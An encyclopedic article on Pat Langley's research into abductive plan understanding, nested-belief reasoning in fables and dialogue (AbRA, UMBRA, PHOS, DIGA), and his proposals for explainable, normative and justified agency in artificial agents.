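# Pat Langley's work on abductive plan understanding and social cognition in agents

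## Inferring one person's plan from their actions, 2011–2013

Pat Langley is an American computer scientist who has worked on machine learning, programs that make scientific discoveries, and computer models of human thought. Since 2011, he and colleagues including Ben Meadows have built a series of programs that infer people's goals, plans and beliefs from descriptions of what they do or say. The two main ones are UMBRA, from 2013, and PENUMBRA, from 2019. Both use hand-written rules and reason by abduction, which means they complete an explanation by making plausible assumptions about things nobody observed. This work later led Langley to propose artificial agents that can explain their own behaviour to people.

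Langley classes this research as "cognitive systems", a branch of artificial intelligence that uses structured knowledge to try to reproduce high-level human thinking, such as planning, reasoning and understanding language. Meadows and Miranda Emery, his co-authors on the first UMBRA paper, worked with him at the University of Auckland. Research in this tradition has a different standard of success from experimental psychology. In *A Computational Account of Everyday Abductive Inference*, Bridewell and Langley (2011) wanted a program whose inferences had the same broad character as human ones, and they did not try to match people's reaction times or error rates on particular tasks.

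### Abduction and plan understanding

Deduction draws only those conclusions that its premises guarantee. Suppose a rule states that a person with a fever and a cough has the flu. Deduction can apply this rule only when both symptoms are known. Abduction can apply it when only the fever is known, by assuming the cough and concluding that the person has the flu. This conclusion may be false, since many things cause fevers, but abduction accepts it because it explains the known facts. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described abduction in the 1870s, and programmers have used it since at least the early 1980s, when the medical system INTERNIST-I used it to diagnose diseases.

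Abduction is well suited to inferring a plan from behaviour, because an observer usually sees only some of the actions and never sees the intention. The task is usually called plan recognition, and *Plan Recognition using Statistical Relational Models* (2014) describes it as predicting an agent's top-level plans from observed actions. Many systems look for only one goal. In *Recognizing Instantiated Goals using Statistical Methods*, Blaylock and Allen treat this as classification and choose the goal G with the highest probability given the actions seen so far, P(G | A₁, …, Aₙ). They acknowledge that this assumes the person has only one goal, and that they do not know how to extend the method to someone who pursues several at once.

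Langley and his colleagues worked on a different task, which they call plan understanding. The program explains observed actions by the goals and activities they belong to, and it need not find one overall goal. It produces a graph in which actions are parts of small activities, which are themselves parts of larger ones. The graph can be partly right. For example, a program may infer that a crew is cutting the power to a street without determining whether this is for a repair or a demolition.

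Similar abductive programs existed well before 2011. Jerry Hobbs and colleagues at the research institute SRI developed "weighted abduction", which they described at length in 1993. It assigns each assumption a numerical cost and chooses the interpretation of a sentence with the lowest total cost. Appelt and Pollack (1992), in *Weighted Abduction For Plan Ascription*, used it to infer the plans behind observed behaviour and argued that it suits reasoning about mental states in general. From 1990 on, Hwee Tou Ng and Raymond Mooney preferred explanations that tie the observations closely together, a property they called coherence. Other researchers used probabilities instead of costs.

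Bridewell and Langley thought that these systems did much of what people do, such as making default assumptions by accepting conditions of a rule without having observed them. They objected to the systems' methods. Most of the systems searched through many competing explanations and scored each as a whole, which becomes slow as the number of rules grows, and most received all the observations at the start. In their view, people take in facts as they arrive and build up a single explanation.

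### AbRA

In 2011, Will Bridewell and Langley presented AbRA, a program meant to perform that kind of inference. They wanted it to replace the inference module of Icarus, Langley's general model of the human mind. That module could only make deductions, and it drew every conclusion it could.

The program's fixed knowledge consists of rules, each with a head that names a higher-level relation or activity and a set of conditions that make it up. The program keeps its current beliefs about the case in a separate, changing working memory. In Bridewell and Langley's worked example, the rules express a folk theory of disease in which flu consists of fever and cough, food poisoning of fever and vomiting, and lung cancer of cough and yellow teeth. Working memory starts with six facts, which together mean that Ann and Bob belong to the same research project, Ann has a fever, and Bob has a cough.

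On each cycle, AbRA selects one belief as its focus, such as "Ann has a symptom", and finds every rule in which that belief could serve as a condition or as the head. All three disease rules qualify. AbRA then scores each rule by how well its elements connect to existing beliefs. It gives a belief one point for each applied rule that includes it, plus extra credit if the belief came from observation, and averages the points over the rule's elements. The flu rule scores 2/5 because two of its five elements, counting the head, match observed facts (Ann has a symptom, and the symptom is a fever). Food poisoning also scores 2/5, and lung cancer scores 1/5. If AbRA applies the flu rule, it adds to working memory the beliefs that Ann has the flu, that she has a second symptom, and that this symptom is a cough. It uses a placeholder for the unseen symptom until an observation supplies a real one.

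The tie between flu and food poisoning shows a weakness of scoring each step locally. Early on, many rules look equally good, and a poor choice affects every later step. Bridewell and Langley added a lookahead procedure that follows chains of rules outward from the focus and favours a rule that leads to something already in memory. They also had AbRA turn first to beliefs that few rules could explain, since it was less likely to choose a wrong rule there. With both changes, the program reliably concluded that Ann and Bob both had the flu. Earlier versions had reached different sets of diseases and had sometimes given one person several.

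A larger test used 107 rules that Ng and Mooney had written for understanding short stories. Early versions of AbRA mixed up separate events, inferring for example that a man had stopped at a restaurant before he robbed a liquor store. The improved version gave plausible readings of several stories. Bridewell and Langley also claimed that the method is efficient, but they reported no running times, so the claim rests on the design, in which each step is confined to the neighbourhood of one belief.

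They acknowledged AbRA's limitations. It could not detect when a new fact contradicted an old belief, or revise that belief. It also could not represent that one event must come before another, or what other people believe or want. UMBRA handled the order of events in 2013 and, soon afterwards, nested beliefs (beliefs about other people's beliefs). Belief revision came later, with PENUMBRA.

### How UMBRA builds an explanation

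In *Seeing Beyond Shadows*, Meadows, Langley and Emery (2013) applied AbRA's approach to plans in a system called UMBRA. Like AbRA, UMBRA uses hierarchical rules and default assumptions, and it builds a single explanation that grows as observations arrive. But the heads of its rules are activities, and the conditions are the actions and situations that make up those activities. Rules can also include constraints on the order of times or the identity of things. For example, a rule can require that the power be off before anyone touches the cable, or that the crew that arrives be the crew that does the work.

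A simplified example from emergency response illustrates the cycle. Someone telephones the power company, a crew travels to Elm Street, the crew takes down a damaged wire, and the police close the road. These four observations enter working memory, and UMBRA looks for rules with at least one element that matches something there. Suppose it finds two. The rule for repairing a power line has five conditions, three of which match: the call, the crew's journey and the removal of the old wire. The power cut and the fitting of a new wire have no match. The rule for clearing a blocked road has four conditions, two of which match: the closure and the crew's journey. The removal of an obstacle and the reopening have no match.

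To apply either rule, UMBRA would have to add the rule's two unmatched conditions as default assumptions. For the power-line repair rule, these are the power cut, which nobody saw, and the new wire, which the crew may not have fitted yet. UMBRA compares the rules by the proportion of each that it would have to assume. This is two fifths for the repair rule and half for the road-clearing rule, so UMBRA applies the repair rule and adds the repair and its two assumptions to working memory.

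The cost also depends on how many elements a rule would newly explain. If an earlier rule had already accounted for the call, the journey and the removal of the wire, the repair rule would explain nothing new, while the road-clearing rule would explain the closure. The program could then prefer the road-clearing rule. This part of the cost steers the program towards observations that still lack an explanation.

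After applying a rule, UMBRA subtracts the rule's cost from a threshold and begins the next cycle, in which the newly added elements can match further rules. For example, a repair may be one condition of restoring electricity to a district, so the explanation extends from actions to larger activities. The process stops when the cost of every remaining candidate exceeds what is left of the threshold.

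UMBRA needs some such limit because each default assumption it adds to working memory can match another rule, which can call for more assumptions. Without a limit, it could keep elaborating a story long after the evidence had run out. Rule applications use up the budget and nothing refills it, so the elaboration must end. The designer chooses the size of the threshold. A larger one lets UMBRA fill in more of a plan, but also more events that never happened.

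UMBRA never retracts anything it has added. If the crew on Elm Street started unloading camp beds, the program could add to its explanation that they were setting up a shelter, but the supposed repair and the assumptions behind it would stay in memory. This keeps processing simple, because the program never has to trace which conclusions depended on a bad assumption. It also makes the order of observations matter a great deal, because later rules can still match an early misreading.

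For some time, the only definition of a correct UMBRA explanation was the procedure that produced it. *Dialogue Understanding in a Logic of Action and Belief* later noted that UMBRA's creators had not formalised its structures or processes, and supplied a separate definition using the situation calculus, a classical logic for reasoning about how actions change the world.

### The Monroe experiments

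Measuring how well a program understands plans requires cases in which the true plan is known. Recordings of people seldom provide this and are expensive to collect, so Nate Blaylock and James Allen generated plans by machine. According to the University of Rochester's *Monroe Plan Corpus*, they chose a goal at random from a library for disaster management, generated a starting situation, and had a modified version of the planner SHOP2 produce a random valid plan for it. They repeated this to produce 5,000 plans with ten types of goal, including repairing a power line, breaking up a riot and setting up a shelter. They report that the job took a desktop computer less than ten minutes. The plans average about 9.5 actions, and an action sits on average 3.8 levels below the overall goal, which leaves a program considerable structure to recover between the two.

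Bridewell and Langley ran this test on AbRA first, using 100 of the plans. They wrote the plan library as 50 rules and gave the program the first quarter, half, three quarters or all of the actions in each plan. They scored its reconstruction of the whole plan by precision, the share of its inferences that were correct, and recall, the share of the correct inferences that it made. They also counted how often it found the top-level goal with the right details. For comparison, they quoted results that Sindhu Raghavan and Mooney had published in 2010 for two methods that combine logical rules with probabilities.

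| Share of actions observed | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbRA, precision on the whole plan | 74% | 74% | 64% | 64% |
| AbRA, recall on the whole plan | 85% | 74% | 50% | 29% |
| AbRA, top-level goal correct | 70% | 53% | 31% | 11% |
| Markov logic networks, top-level goal | 79% | 37% | 17% | 7% |
| Bayesian abductive logic programs, top-level goal | 92% | 57% | 25% | 9% |

When AbRA was given fewer actions, its recall dropped by almost two thirds but its precision hardly fell, so it mostly made fewer inferences that were about as reliable. With a quarter of the actions, the lowest share tested, AbRA could name the top-level goal in only 11 of 100 cases, yet nearly two thirds of its inferences about the plan were right. This is a fair argument for plan understanding as a task, since a system that reported only the top-level goal would have had little to offer at that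 point.

The comparison with the probabilistic methods is weaker evidence. The figures for those methods come from 1,000 plans and give credit for partly correct goals, and Bridewell and Langley said that they are not directly comparable with AbRA's. They still took the results as a sign that the three approaches have similar abilities. That seems right for incomplete plans, where AbRA's results are close to those of the Bayesian programs, but on complete plans AbRA was 22 points behind.

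Meadows and colleagues again used problems from the Monroe corpus to test UMBRA. They found that the program had a basic ability to construct plausible explanations, and that its performance declined gradually as they reduced the fraction of actions it observed. Results were comparable whether UMBRA interpreted the actions incrementally or received them all as a batch.

That last finding is the most informative of the three because UMBRA commits to interpretations early and can never retract them. It should therefore do worse when it has to start interpreting before all the evidence is in. On these plans the disadvantage was small, which lends some support to Langley's earlier assumption in AbRA that extending a single explanation step by step can substitute for a wider search.

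Monroe is an easy test of that approach, however. Its plans come from a library, so a program whose rules encode the same library has exactly the right knowledge. Each plan also serves a single goal and contains no mistakes. In Blaylock and Allen's own experiments, a statistical recogniser was trained on 4,500 Monroe plans and tested on the other 500, and its predictions of the goal type were right 95.6% of the time. When the same method was applied to 457 sessions in which real people carried out tasks on a Linux computer, its predictions were right 37.6% of the time. Some of the gap arose because the Linux data offered fewer examples to learn from and more goals to choose between, but some came from how people behaved. One user who had to find a file by its name kept trying a command that searches for text inside files, and for the rest of the session the recogniser predicted that he was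 looking for text. Such actions can also mislead a rule-based program, and UMBRA could not withdraw a wrong interpretation once it had made one.

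## Inferring what people believe about each other, 2013–2015

The Linux user who searched for text when he needed a file's name probably misunderstood what his command did, and an observer can explain his actions by attributing that false belief to him. The first version of UMBRA could not do this because its working memory held only the program's own beliefs. Meadows, Langley and Emery began to remove this limit in 2013, using fables as test material. Fables are short, and many of their plots depend on one character's mistake or another's lie, so a program will misread them if it cannot separate the facts of the story from what the characters believe.

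### Beliefs inside beliefs

The extended UMBRA stores a mental state as a statement with four parts: who holds it, what its content is, when it starts and when it ends. In simplified notation,

belief(sheep, sick(lion), 2, 6)

means that the sheep believes from time 2 to time 6 that the lion is sick. Goals have the same form. The content of a belief can itself be a belief or a goal, which makes a nested belief:

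belief(lion, belief(sheep, sick(lion), 2, 6), 3, 6)

Here the lion believes, from time 3 to time 6, that the sheep thinks he is sick. Each level of belief needs its own times because the lion learns of the sheep's mistake only after the sheep has made it. The end times also let a program that never retracts anything keep the sheep's old belief in memory after the sheep finds out the truth, as something it believed until time 6.

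UMBRA can reason about other minds using ordinary rules, without special ones. For example, it might have a rule that an animal is sick if it stays in its den and groans, and its working memory might contain the sheep's beliefs that the lion is staying in his den and that he is groaning. UMBRA sets aside the shared part of these two statements, "the sheep believes", and matches the rule against the rest. It then puts the shared part back on the conclusion and adds to memory that the sheep believes the lion is sick, without itself concluding that he is.

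Default assumptions work at this level too. If UMBRA is given only that the sheep has seen the lion in his den, it can assume that the sheep also believes the lion is groaning. The same procedure applies to what the lion believes the sheep believes. This saves a lot of rule-writing, but it assumes that everyone in the story reasons with UMBRA's own rules, so UMBRA could not explain the behavior of a sheep with different ideas about lions.

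Meadows and his colleagues also separated knowledge about social interaction from knowledge about the domain, which later became part of Langley's general hypothesis about social cognition. A domain rule might concern dens, illness or hunting, while a social rule might describe deception, in which one agent wants another to believe something the first thinks is false. Because the social rule doesn't depend on the domain, it can apply to any story that involves deception.

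### The old lion and the sheep

In one of the fables, a lion too old to hunt lies in his den and pretends to be sick. A sheep comes to visit him, and he eats it. The story has few outward events, and most of the explanation consists of unobservable mental states.

In simplified form, the explanation starts with the lion's goal of eating the sheep. He cannot catch it, so he needs it to come to him. An ordinary rule about manners states that animals visit a neighbour who is sick. UMBRA can apply this rule inside the sheep's mind: the sheep believes that the lion is sick, and so it has the goal of visiting him. It can also apply the rule one level deeper, in the lion's beliefs about the sheep, which accounts for the lion's expectation that his trick will work. The remaining pieces are that the lion believes he is healthy and that he has the goal

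goal(lion, belief(sheep, sick(lion)))

with the times left out. These two pieces match the social rule for deception, which connects the lion's performance in the den to the meal that follows.

This explanation includes both "the lion is sick" and "the lion is not sick", but they don't contradict each other because the sheep believes the first and the lion believes the second. UMBRA must attribute each statement correctly the first time, since it could not later withdraw a conclusion that the lion really was sick.

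### Tests on eight fables

Meadows and his colleagues tested the extended program on eight fables. For each, they wrote a target explanation, the full set of statements that a correct reading should contain. UMBRA received less than 40 percent of the target as input and had to infer the rest, which it did with good precision and recall. Its knowledge included about 60 operators, which are rules for actions, and 13 predicates for social relations. Only about a tenth of the operators were needed, so the program also had to avoid adding irrelevant actions to the story.

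Two lesion studies then removed one extension at a time and showed that both extensions improved UMBRA's explanations. Without the ability to apply its rules inside nested beliefs, UMBRA could still receive the fact that the sheep walked to the den, but it could not infer the sheep's reason for going from what the sheep believed. Without its social rules, it could represent the lion's goal and the sheep's belief but had no general knowledge of deception to connect them.

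The lesion studies are better evidence than the overall scores. The same people wrote the scenarios, the rules and the target explanations, so a high score shows mainly that the method can construct an explanation when given suitable rules. A lesion study compares UMBRA with a reduced version of itself on the same stories, so rules that suit the stories help both versions. Neither test shows how UMBRA would do on a fable for which nobody had prepared rules.

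UMBRA received the fables as statements in logic rather than as text, so whoever translated a story decided how much of its interpretation to supply. For example, "the lion lay down and groaned" leaves the deception to be inferred, while "the lion pretended to be sick" reveals much of it. A Northwestern University dissertation, *A Pragmatic Approach to Computational Narrative Understanding*, had addressed this problem with EA NLU, a language-understanding system that applied the same principles of interpretation to every text and so left experimenters less room to tailor the input. The system interpreted a set of Aesop's fables well enough to capture the intended lesson of each.

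### What a speaker reveals

Conversation offers more direct evidence of mental states than silent behaviour does, since people often say what they believe and want. Around 1980, James Allen and C. Raymond Perrault began to analyse speech acts as parts of plans. A speech act is what a speaker does by saying something, such as informing, asking or proposing. Researchers in this tradition define each act by how it relates to the participants' beliefs and goals, so a program that recognises the act can infer the mental states behind it. Langley's *Abductive understanding of dialogues about joint activities* (2014) describes a version of UMBRA that does this by abduction.

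The program has rules for six speech acts. In the Inform rule, a speaker believes some content and has the goal that a listener believe it too, and after the speech act the listener believes it. The rule does not specify the content, so it can apply to an injury, a train time or another person's opinion.

In one dialogue, a medic tells an adviser, "We have a man injured!" UMBRA receives this as a logical statement that the medic informed the adviser of an injury. From the Inform rule, it infers that the medic believes a man is injured, that he wants the adviser to believe this, and that the adviser now does. It can also apply the rule from the medic's point of view and infer that the medic believes the adviser knows about the injury. Some of these inferences can then match domain rules, such as a rule that a medic who believes someone is injured has the goal of treating him.

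Another 15 rules form a grammar of dialogue, which describes how speech acts combine into longer exchanges, such as a question with its answer or a proposal with its acceptance. Like the higher-level activities in the Monroe plans, these rules join separate observations into a larger structure and give the program grounds for assuming a speech act it did not observe.

Langley ran UMBRA on four dialogue scenarios. When the program received all the speech acts, it reached 97.7 percent precision and 97.3 percent recall overall. Langley then removed some of the speech acts from the input. One test left out implicit replies, which a speaker gives without putting them into words. For example, an adviser who responds to a report of an injury by asking where the man is bleeding has implicitly acknowledged the report. Two other tests kept only one speaker's side of the conversation.

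| Speech acts given to UMBRA | Recall |
|---|---|
| All | 97.3% |
| All except implicit replies | 80.3% |
| First one-sided test | 55.5% |
| Second one-sided test | 65.7% |

Recall fell because each speech act supports several inferences, and much of what it conveys is available nowhere else. UMBRA can assume from a question about where the man is bleeding that the medic answered, but it cannot infer that the answer was "his left leg". The explanation then lacks the medic's belief about the leg, the adviser's matching belief, and everything that would have followed from either. Leaving out implicit replies lowered recall less, by 17 points, because they usually have little content of their own. A drop of that size still suggests that much of the target explanation concerned who had accepted what.

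The nearly perfect scores on complete dialogues are less impressive than they look because Langley's group again supplied the scenarios, the rules and the correct answers. The input was also already in logical form, so UMBRA never had to decide whether "You could apply pressure" was a proposal or a remark. The scenarios contained no deception or misunderstanding, which fit the Inform rule's assumption that speakers mean what they say and listeners understand it. The tests with missing speech acts are more informative because UMBRA had to go beyond what it had been told. The fables did contain lies, but UMBRA inferred the animals' mental states mostly from their actions. Langley's experiments therefore did not show how well the program would follow a conversation in which one person was lying to the other.

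### From interpreting a conversation to joining one

Langley's group also used this kind of inference in DIGA, an architecture that advises a medic through conversation. DIGA takes in the medic's speech act, infers the beliefs and goals behind it, and uses these to choose its reply. If the medic reports heavy bleeding, for example, DIGA can infer that he wants to stop it. If its knowledge includes a suitable treatment and nothing indicates that the medic has thought of it, DIGA can propose that treatment. If it has no information about where the wound is, it can ask.

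A wrong inference does more harm here than in the earlier tests. An adviser who wrongly assumes that a medic knows about an allergy may fail to mention it, whereas an observer who makes the same assumption has made one error in an explanation.

DIGA's knowledge of dialogue is separate from its knowledge of medicine. The rules for asking, informing and proposing contain nothing about wounds, so an adviser in another field could in principle use them.

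The situation-calculus definition of a correct UMBRA explanation came in 2015, from Alfredo Gabaldon and Langley in *Dialogue Understanding in a Logic of Action and Belief*. In this logic, a situation is the history of all the actions so far. If S₀ is the initial situation, then

do(inform(medic, adviser, injured(man)), S₀)

is the situation after the medic has reported the injury. Facts that can change, including what someone believes, are true or false relative to a situation. The adviser may not know about the injury in S₀ but know about it in the next situation. This suits dialogue well, because each speech act produces a new situation with different beliefs in it.

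Gabaldon and Langley used this notation to specify the inference task that UMBRA performs, and they stated some properties of the formalization that are desirable for understanding a dialogue as it unfolds. The benefit is mainly theoretical. Researchers can check whether an explanation meets the specification without running UMBRA, and they can judge other algorithms by the same standard, but the specification does not make UMBRA's rules a more accurate description of how people talk.

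### Gordon's triangles

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animated film in which two triangles and a circle move in and around a box with a hinged opening. Viewers told similar stories in which the shapes had goals, emotions and relationships. In 2015 Maslan, Roemmele and Andrew Gordon turned this into Triangle-COPA, a test for reasoning programs. It has 100 questions, each with a short sequence of events and two possible interpretations. The events and answers are written in logical form as well as in English, so a program does not watch any film. Several human raters had to agree unanimously on the right answer to each question. A program that guesses will get about half of them right.

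In *Commonsense Interpretation of Triangle Behavior* (2016), Gordon solved 91 of the 100 problems with a different kind of abduction from UMBRA's. He wrote 136 rules by hand, each giving a possible reason for an event or a mental state, and estimated a probability for each. His program searches for sets of assumptions that would logically imply all the observed events. It ranks these sets by multiplying the probabilities in each, treating them as independent.

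In one question, a circle runs up to a small triangle and pushes it, and a big triangle then chases the circle. The program has to decide whether the big triangle is angry or wants to greet a friend. Gordon gives an unexplained chase a probability of 0.01. To explain the chase by anger, the program multiplies four numbers: 0.2 for the rule that an angry character gives chase, 0.9 for the rule that a character gets angry when someone attacks a character it likes, 0.2 for the liking and 0.1 for the attack. The product is 0.0036, so if the chase were the only event, it would be better left unexplained.

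But the program has already assumed an attack to explain the circle's approach and the push, so it does not count the 0.1 for that assumption again. Explaining the chase by anger then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036, which is higher than the 0.01 for leaving it unexplained. The whole interpretation has a probability of 0.000054, compared with 0.000015 if the chase stays unexplained. Only the order of these numbers matters. Multiplying probabilities this way favours explanations that connect several observations, much as Ng and Mooney's coherence measure did.

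In 56 of the 100 questions, the correct answer followed from the program's most probable interpretation. For the other 35 it solved, the program had to consider less probable interpretations to choose between the two answers. Gordon warned that the score depended heavily on rules he had written for these particular questions, and that Triangle-COPA was meant for developing programs rather than for a competition on unseen problems. His result therefore has the same main weakness as the fable results, but the questions are public and human raters agreed on the answers, so other researchers can test their own methods on them. The 91 percent cannot be directly compared with UMBRA's 97 percent, because choosing between two answers is much easier than producing a whole explanation.

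The nine failures are more useful for a comparison. Seven concerned how characters would feel as a result of events, such as two friends whom a third character pulls apart. Gordon's program reasons backwards from observations to their causes, and the friends' unhappiness explains nothing in the description, so the program had no reason to infer it. UMBRA can start from any element that a rule contains, including an early one, and assume the later ones, as it does when it infers that a listener now believes what he has heard. With a suitable rule it could in principle reach the friends' unhappiness too. Two of the nine involved inaction, such as a triangle hesitating at a door, which the logical description left out. (One of these was also a question about feelings.)

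The remaining failure occurred because the search was too large. Gordon's program could examine millions of sets of assumptions in seconds for a typical question, but one question described a family farewell in 11 logical statements, several with the same predicate, which left too many combinations to search even in hours. UMBRA avoids such large searches, as Bridewell and Langley had intended AbRA to do, but it has no alternative interpretation to use when its first is wrong.

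## Explaining interpretations and decisions to people, from 2015

"Explanation" can mean accounting for what others do, as UMBRA does when it infers that a lion is deceiving a sheep, or telling a person why one reached a conclusion or took an action. A program can infer the lion's plan correctly without being able to tell anyone why it drew that inference. Until 2015, Langley's group worked mostly on explaining what others do. They then began to study how a program could answer questions, and later how an agent could give reasons for its own behaviour.

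### Answering questions about a story

In *An Integrated Account of Explanation and Question Answering*, Meadows, Heald and Langley (2015) paired UMBRA with a question-answering program called PHOS. They tested the pair on material from a first-grade reading book. In one passage, a hungry spider spins a web, then a bug flies into it and sticks. The passage doesn't say that the spider is going to eat the bug, but a child can answer a question about it.

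Their account makes four assumptions about both explaining a passage and answering questions about it. Both tasks require inference, because texts leave so much out. The inferences form a connected graph of beliefs and applied rules, and some of those beliefs must be default assumptions. The graph grows one rule at a time, so work on an early question can help with a later one. UMBRA already worked this way, and the new claim was that question answering does too.

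UMBRA builds up from observations to larger activities, while PHOS works down from a question to facts that could support an answer. A question such as "Who cannot see the web, and why?" becomes a few logical statements with variables for the creature and the cause. PHOS puts these on a list of statements that need support and takes them one at a time. It can match a statement to an existing belief, assume it, or apply a rule whose conclusion matches it, and the rule's conditions then need support too. Each option has a cost, and PHOS chooses at random, with better options more likely. When it finds a value for a variable, such as the bug for the creature, it fills in that value throughout the question. It has an answer once every statement on the list has support, and it gives up if the total cost grows too high.

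Afterwards PHOS keeps the whole graph, including the question. For example, it can learn from "Did the hungry spider sleep?" that some spider is hungry, as a human reader would, and this can help with later questions. But keeping the question also leaves the program open to leading questions, since a false premise would stay in memory too.

Meadows and his colleagues wrote three questions for each of five passages and translated everything into logic by hand. Both programs had all 60 rules that the five passages required. An answer with a single wrong detail counted as wrong. They first varied how much effort each program could use and measured PHOS's recall.

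| Effort UMBRA spent beforehand | Recall, PHOS with scarce resources | Recall, PHOS with plentiful resources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Scarce | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Plentiful | 0.37 | 0.55 |

When PHOS was short of resources, having UMBRA explain the passage in advance roughly doubled its recall, and more work by UMBRA cut the average effort per answer by 40 to 60 percent. With plentiful resources, PHOS did equally well without UMBRA, so the explanation saved effort but did not expand what PHOS could answer. The experimenters also discarded UMBRA's incorrect inferences before running PHOS, because PHOS halts if its input looks inconsistent. The results therefore measure the benefit of a correct explanation but not the harm that a faulty one might do.

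They then removed PHOS's ability to apply rules. PHOS succeeded on 13 percent of runs, only because it returned "false" by default, which happened to be the right answer to two questions. It could not answer any of the others by looking up stored facts.

In the last test, Meadows and his colleagues pooled all 227 facts from the five passages, expecting PHOS to do more processing but still find the answers. Instead, recall fell from 0.53 to 0.37, and the average cost of an answer fell from about 1,500 to 762. PHOS had used irrelevant facts to fill gaps that would otherwise have needed high-cost assumptions. For example, it might classify one sparsely described event as both eating and having a goal, because nothing in its knowledge ruled that out. Meadows and his colleagues called their claim partially refuted and proposed adding more discriminating knowledge. The result also matters for UMBRA,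 which likewise prefers interpretations that need few assumptions, because a wrong interpretation can need fewer assumptions than the right one when many irrelevant facts are present.

### Asking the program about itself

PHOS's questions were all about the passages. Someone working with an adviser program would also want to ask about the program's own conclusions, such as "Why do you think the medic wants help?" The following example illustrates how an UMBRA graph could supply the answer, but it is not a result that Langley's group reported.

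Suppose a medic tells an adviser that a man is injured and then asks what to do. Suppose also that UMBRA has a rule under which one person wants another's help if he has a goal, does not know how to achieve it, and asks the other person about it. Once UMBRA has applied the rule, its graph connects the conclusion to three conditions:

| Condition | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The medic asked the adviser what to do | Observation |
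| The medic has the goal of treating the man | Inference from his report of the injury |
| The medic does not know how to treat the man | Default assumption |

To answer the question, a program would find the conclusion in the graph, look up the rule that produced it, and state the rule's conditions: the medic asked what to do, he wants to treat the man, and he presumably does not know how. If the person then asked why the program inferred that the medic wants to treat the man, it could go one level down in the graph and answer that the medic reported an injury, so he believes there is one, and that a medic who believes someone is injured has the goal of treating him.

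The assumption is the most useful part of this answer because the listener may be able to correct it. For example, the medic may know how to treat the wound and be asking for permission to use a scarce drug.

The graph contains only the rules that UMBRA applied, so a program could not use it to explain why it had rejected another interpretation unless it had also stored the rejected candidates and their costs. The right answer depends on what the listener believes, which the program has to estimate. Someone who heard the conversation already knows that the medic asked a question and needs only the assumption, but a commander who arrives later needs all three conditions.

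Langley (2017), in *Interactive Cognitive Systems and Social Intelligence*, gave this kind of reasoning a central place in his theory of the mind. His social cognition hypothesis is that intelligence requires the ability to represent other agents' mental states and reason about them. It extends two hypotheses that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set out in 1976. The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a system that stores and manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. The heuristic search hypothesis is that such a system solves problems by generating possible solutions and modifying them step by step. A program that proves theorems in isolation could fit both descriptions without representing other agents' mental states, as Langley's hypothesis requires.

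His group's experiments support the narrower claim that reasoning inside nested beliefs helps UMBRA understand fables, many of which have plots driven by deception. UMBRA did worse on them when Meadows and his colleagues removed this ability. Whether intelligence in general requires it depends on which tasks one counts as intelligent, which a lesion study cannot determine.

### Agents that give reasons for what they did

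In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) used the term explainable agency for an agent's ability to account for its own behaviour. Their main example is a robot that plans and carries out a military mission, then gives a summary report at a debriefing and answers a supervisor's questions, such as why it abandoned a high-priority goal to pursue another one. They expected explaining a mission to be much harder than explaining a single choice, as a film recommender might, because a mission involves a long series of decisions that depend on each other.

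They listed four things such an agent must be able to do:

- Explain its planning decisions, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it chose as it did.
- Report its actions at whatever level of detail the listener needs, and relate them to its goals, plans and inferences.
- Explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and discuss what it would have done in other circumstances.
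- Express all this through beliefs, goals and activities that people recognise, whatever notation it uses internally.

To do these things, they argued, an agent needs three components. The first is a way to represent its choices and the criteria behind them, as well as the states and actions that any planner represents. The second is an episodic memory, a record of its experience that contains the options it considered, its reasons for choosing among them, and any surprises during execution. The third is a way to interpret a question, find the relevant part of that memory and put it into words. The episodic memory would fill the gap in the medic example because it keeps rejected options as well as chosen ones. Langley and colleagues compared this memory to the commentary that Newell and Simon collected from people who thought aloud while solving problems.

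They knew of no system that had all four abilities. The closest were military agents from 1994 and 2004 that recorded their decisions, gave reasons for them and answered "what if" questions. But those agents acted on prepared knowledge and did not generate their own plans.

Langley and his colleagues proposed evaluating the agent by asking people how clear and suitable its answers were and how much they trusted it. They also suggested testing whether people could predict the agent's behaviour in new situations after talking to it. The prediction test seems better because a fluent agent might win trust with invented reasons, but those reasons would be a poor guide to what it did next.

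### Justified agency

An agent can explain a decision truthfully and still give a bad reason for it. Few people, for example, would accept a delivery robot's explanation that it drove along the pavement because that was the fastest route. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) therefore added social norms to his account of explainable agents, by which he meant laws, military orders, customs and moral principles.

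In Langley's central example, a man drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and drives on a sidewalk, though he takes care not to hit anyone. Afterwards he explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger, and that this mattered more than traffic laws or politeness. His explanation refers to both the norms he broke and the one he put above them. Langley calls an agent normative if it follows its society's norms as far as possible, and says it has justified agency if it also explains its activities in terms of those norms.

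Designers can represent norms as rules about what an agent must or must not do, which resembles an ethics of duty, or as numbers that give better outcomes higher values, which resembles an ethics of consequences. Langley favoured combining the two. Each norm would work much like a goal and have a value that could change with the situation. The planner would then weigh stopping at a red light against saving a friend's life as it weighs any two conflicting goals, and it would store the comparison in episodic memory so that the agent could answer questions about it later.

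This led him to hypothesize that any system with both explainable and normative agency will also have justified agency, without additional mechanisms. Langley pointed out that the hypothesis could be false, even though it can sound true by definition. An agent might follow norms and accurately report its reasons, yet give answers that people do not accept as justifications. For example, the statement "I ran the light because that plan had the higher score" could be correct and still leave out why a life should count for more than a traffic law. Questions about norms may need a new kind of answer, or norms may differ from goals in a way that matters for planning.

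To test this hypothesis, Langley proposed a lesion study. Researchers would build two extensions to an existing agent architecture, one for explaining past activities and one for following norms. After demonstrating each separately, they would combine them and ask the agent to justify its actions in scenarios where norms conflict. Acceptable answers would support the hypothesis, and researchers should be able to learn from bad ones what was missing. His first choice of setting was simulated city driving, because it mixes personal goals with laws, customs and moral principles. The researchers would also have to decide in advance what makes a justification acceptable, or they could explain away almost any failure.

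Langley described the PUG architecture in a talk at MIT, *Integrating Plan Generation, Execution, and Monitoring for Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*. PUG attaches values to symbolic goals, simulates plans before choosing one, and makes a new plan when something unexpected happens. Langley also outlined how he would extend it to explain itself and follow norms.

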